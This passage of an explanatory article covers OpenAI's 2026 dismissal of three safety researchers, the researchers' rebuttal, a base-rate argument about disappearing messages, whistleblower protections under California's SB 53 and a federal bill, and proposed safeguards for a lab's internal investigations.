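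OpenAI announced on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and described a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The statement didn't identify the information or the policies. OpenAI had a legitimate interest to protect, since staff can leak a model's design in conversation, and disappearing messages stop an employer from checking what they have shared.

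OpenAI's statement came a day after the researchers had posted an open letter to its safety oversight bodies. In the letter, they denied being the source of the September article, and said it had damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree limits on models that people can't monitor. They also gave an account of each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The company was still writing its policies for such work while he did it.
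- Balesni discussed monitoring commitments with people outside OpenAI, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives. He removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and had asked IT staff to remove her access when she no longer needed it. They failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

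The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may hold messages that prove its case, and the researchers' letter doesn't address the Signal chats. But if the policies were as clear as OpenAI claims, it could publish them without revealing secrets about its models. That would test the researchers' claim that the company was still making up the rules.

Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking by itself. Suppose that 2 of 400 people with access are leaking, that both use disappearing messages, and that 30 per cent of their harmless colleagues do too. Only about one in 61 of the people who use them would then be a leaker. An employer would be justified in asking a user what they had discussed, and in disciplining them if they had broken a rule that staff keep work messages, but neither using the feature nor breaking the rule would establish a leak.

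Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. No published survey has tested this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers" and requesting answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, Constantin reported.

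### What whistleblower law protects

AI company staff called for stronger protection in an open letter in June 2024. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). That August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company about its non-disclosure agreements. His letter reproduces the headline of a *Washington Post* report that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of illegally barring staff from airing safety risks (Grassley, 2024).

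California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

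SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 would probably not have protected chats with Greenblatt or METR, whatever their purpose, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. The three researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising a qualifying danger internally and used the chats as a pretext. SB 53 also leaves out contractors and most engineers who don't work on safety. An older California law protects all employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a lab can take serious risks without breaking any law.

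The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors and let people report to Congress as well as to regulators and managers. It would also protect reports of a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI. An engineer who told a regulator that 400 people could copy the weights, when only 20 needed that access, would have a good claim to protection.

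Neither SB 53 nor the bill protects someone who takes a concern to a journalist or an independent safety group. One argument for that limit is that a recruiter can pose as either. But a regulator may lack the expertise to judge a technical warning, and a manager may be responsible for the problem. A lab could close part of the gap itself by naming outside evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements and letting any employee contact them without permission.

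### Safeguards a lab could adopt

The most important safeguard is to separate investigators from managers. A manager could refer a concern about an employee but couldn't choose what investigators search, see the results as they come in, or decide the outcome. Investigators would report to the general counsel and a board committee, or directly to the committee if the case involved an executive or someone who had criticised one.

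Before opening anyone's logs or messages, an investigator should write down the specific act that justifies the search, such as copying restricted files or using a colleague's login. Opinions, petitions and lawful reports would never qualify. An auditor could later compare the stated reason with what the investigator searched. If the search turned up an unrelated minor breach, the lab would treat it like the same breach by any other employee.

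Monitoring should exclude the hotline and messages to lawyers, regulators and approved evaluators. If a flagged employee has raised a safety concern in the past year, someone outside the security team and the employee's department should approve any penalty. A disloyal employee might file a complaint to gain this protection, so the lab should still be able to pause the employee's raw access immediately while continuing full pay.

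Rules on outside contacts should state who may talk to which organisations, what they must remove from documents before sharing them, and which messaging apps they may use. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such rules. Written rules would protect secrets better than an unwritten norm, and employees who followed them could prove that they had complied.

Anyone facing dismissal or a lasting loss of access should receive the substance of the allegation in writing and have at least ten working days to answer. A panel of three could hear the appeal, with two members from outside the security team, as in appeals over government clearances. Managers should not have access to ordinary vetting files, and the lab should delete the files once it no longer needs them.

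Each year the lab could publish how many investigations it opened, how many led to a penalty and how many penalties the panel overturned. It could also report how many of the people investigated had previously raised a safety concern. If 10% of all staff had raised one but 40% of those investigated had, the board should find out why.
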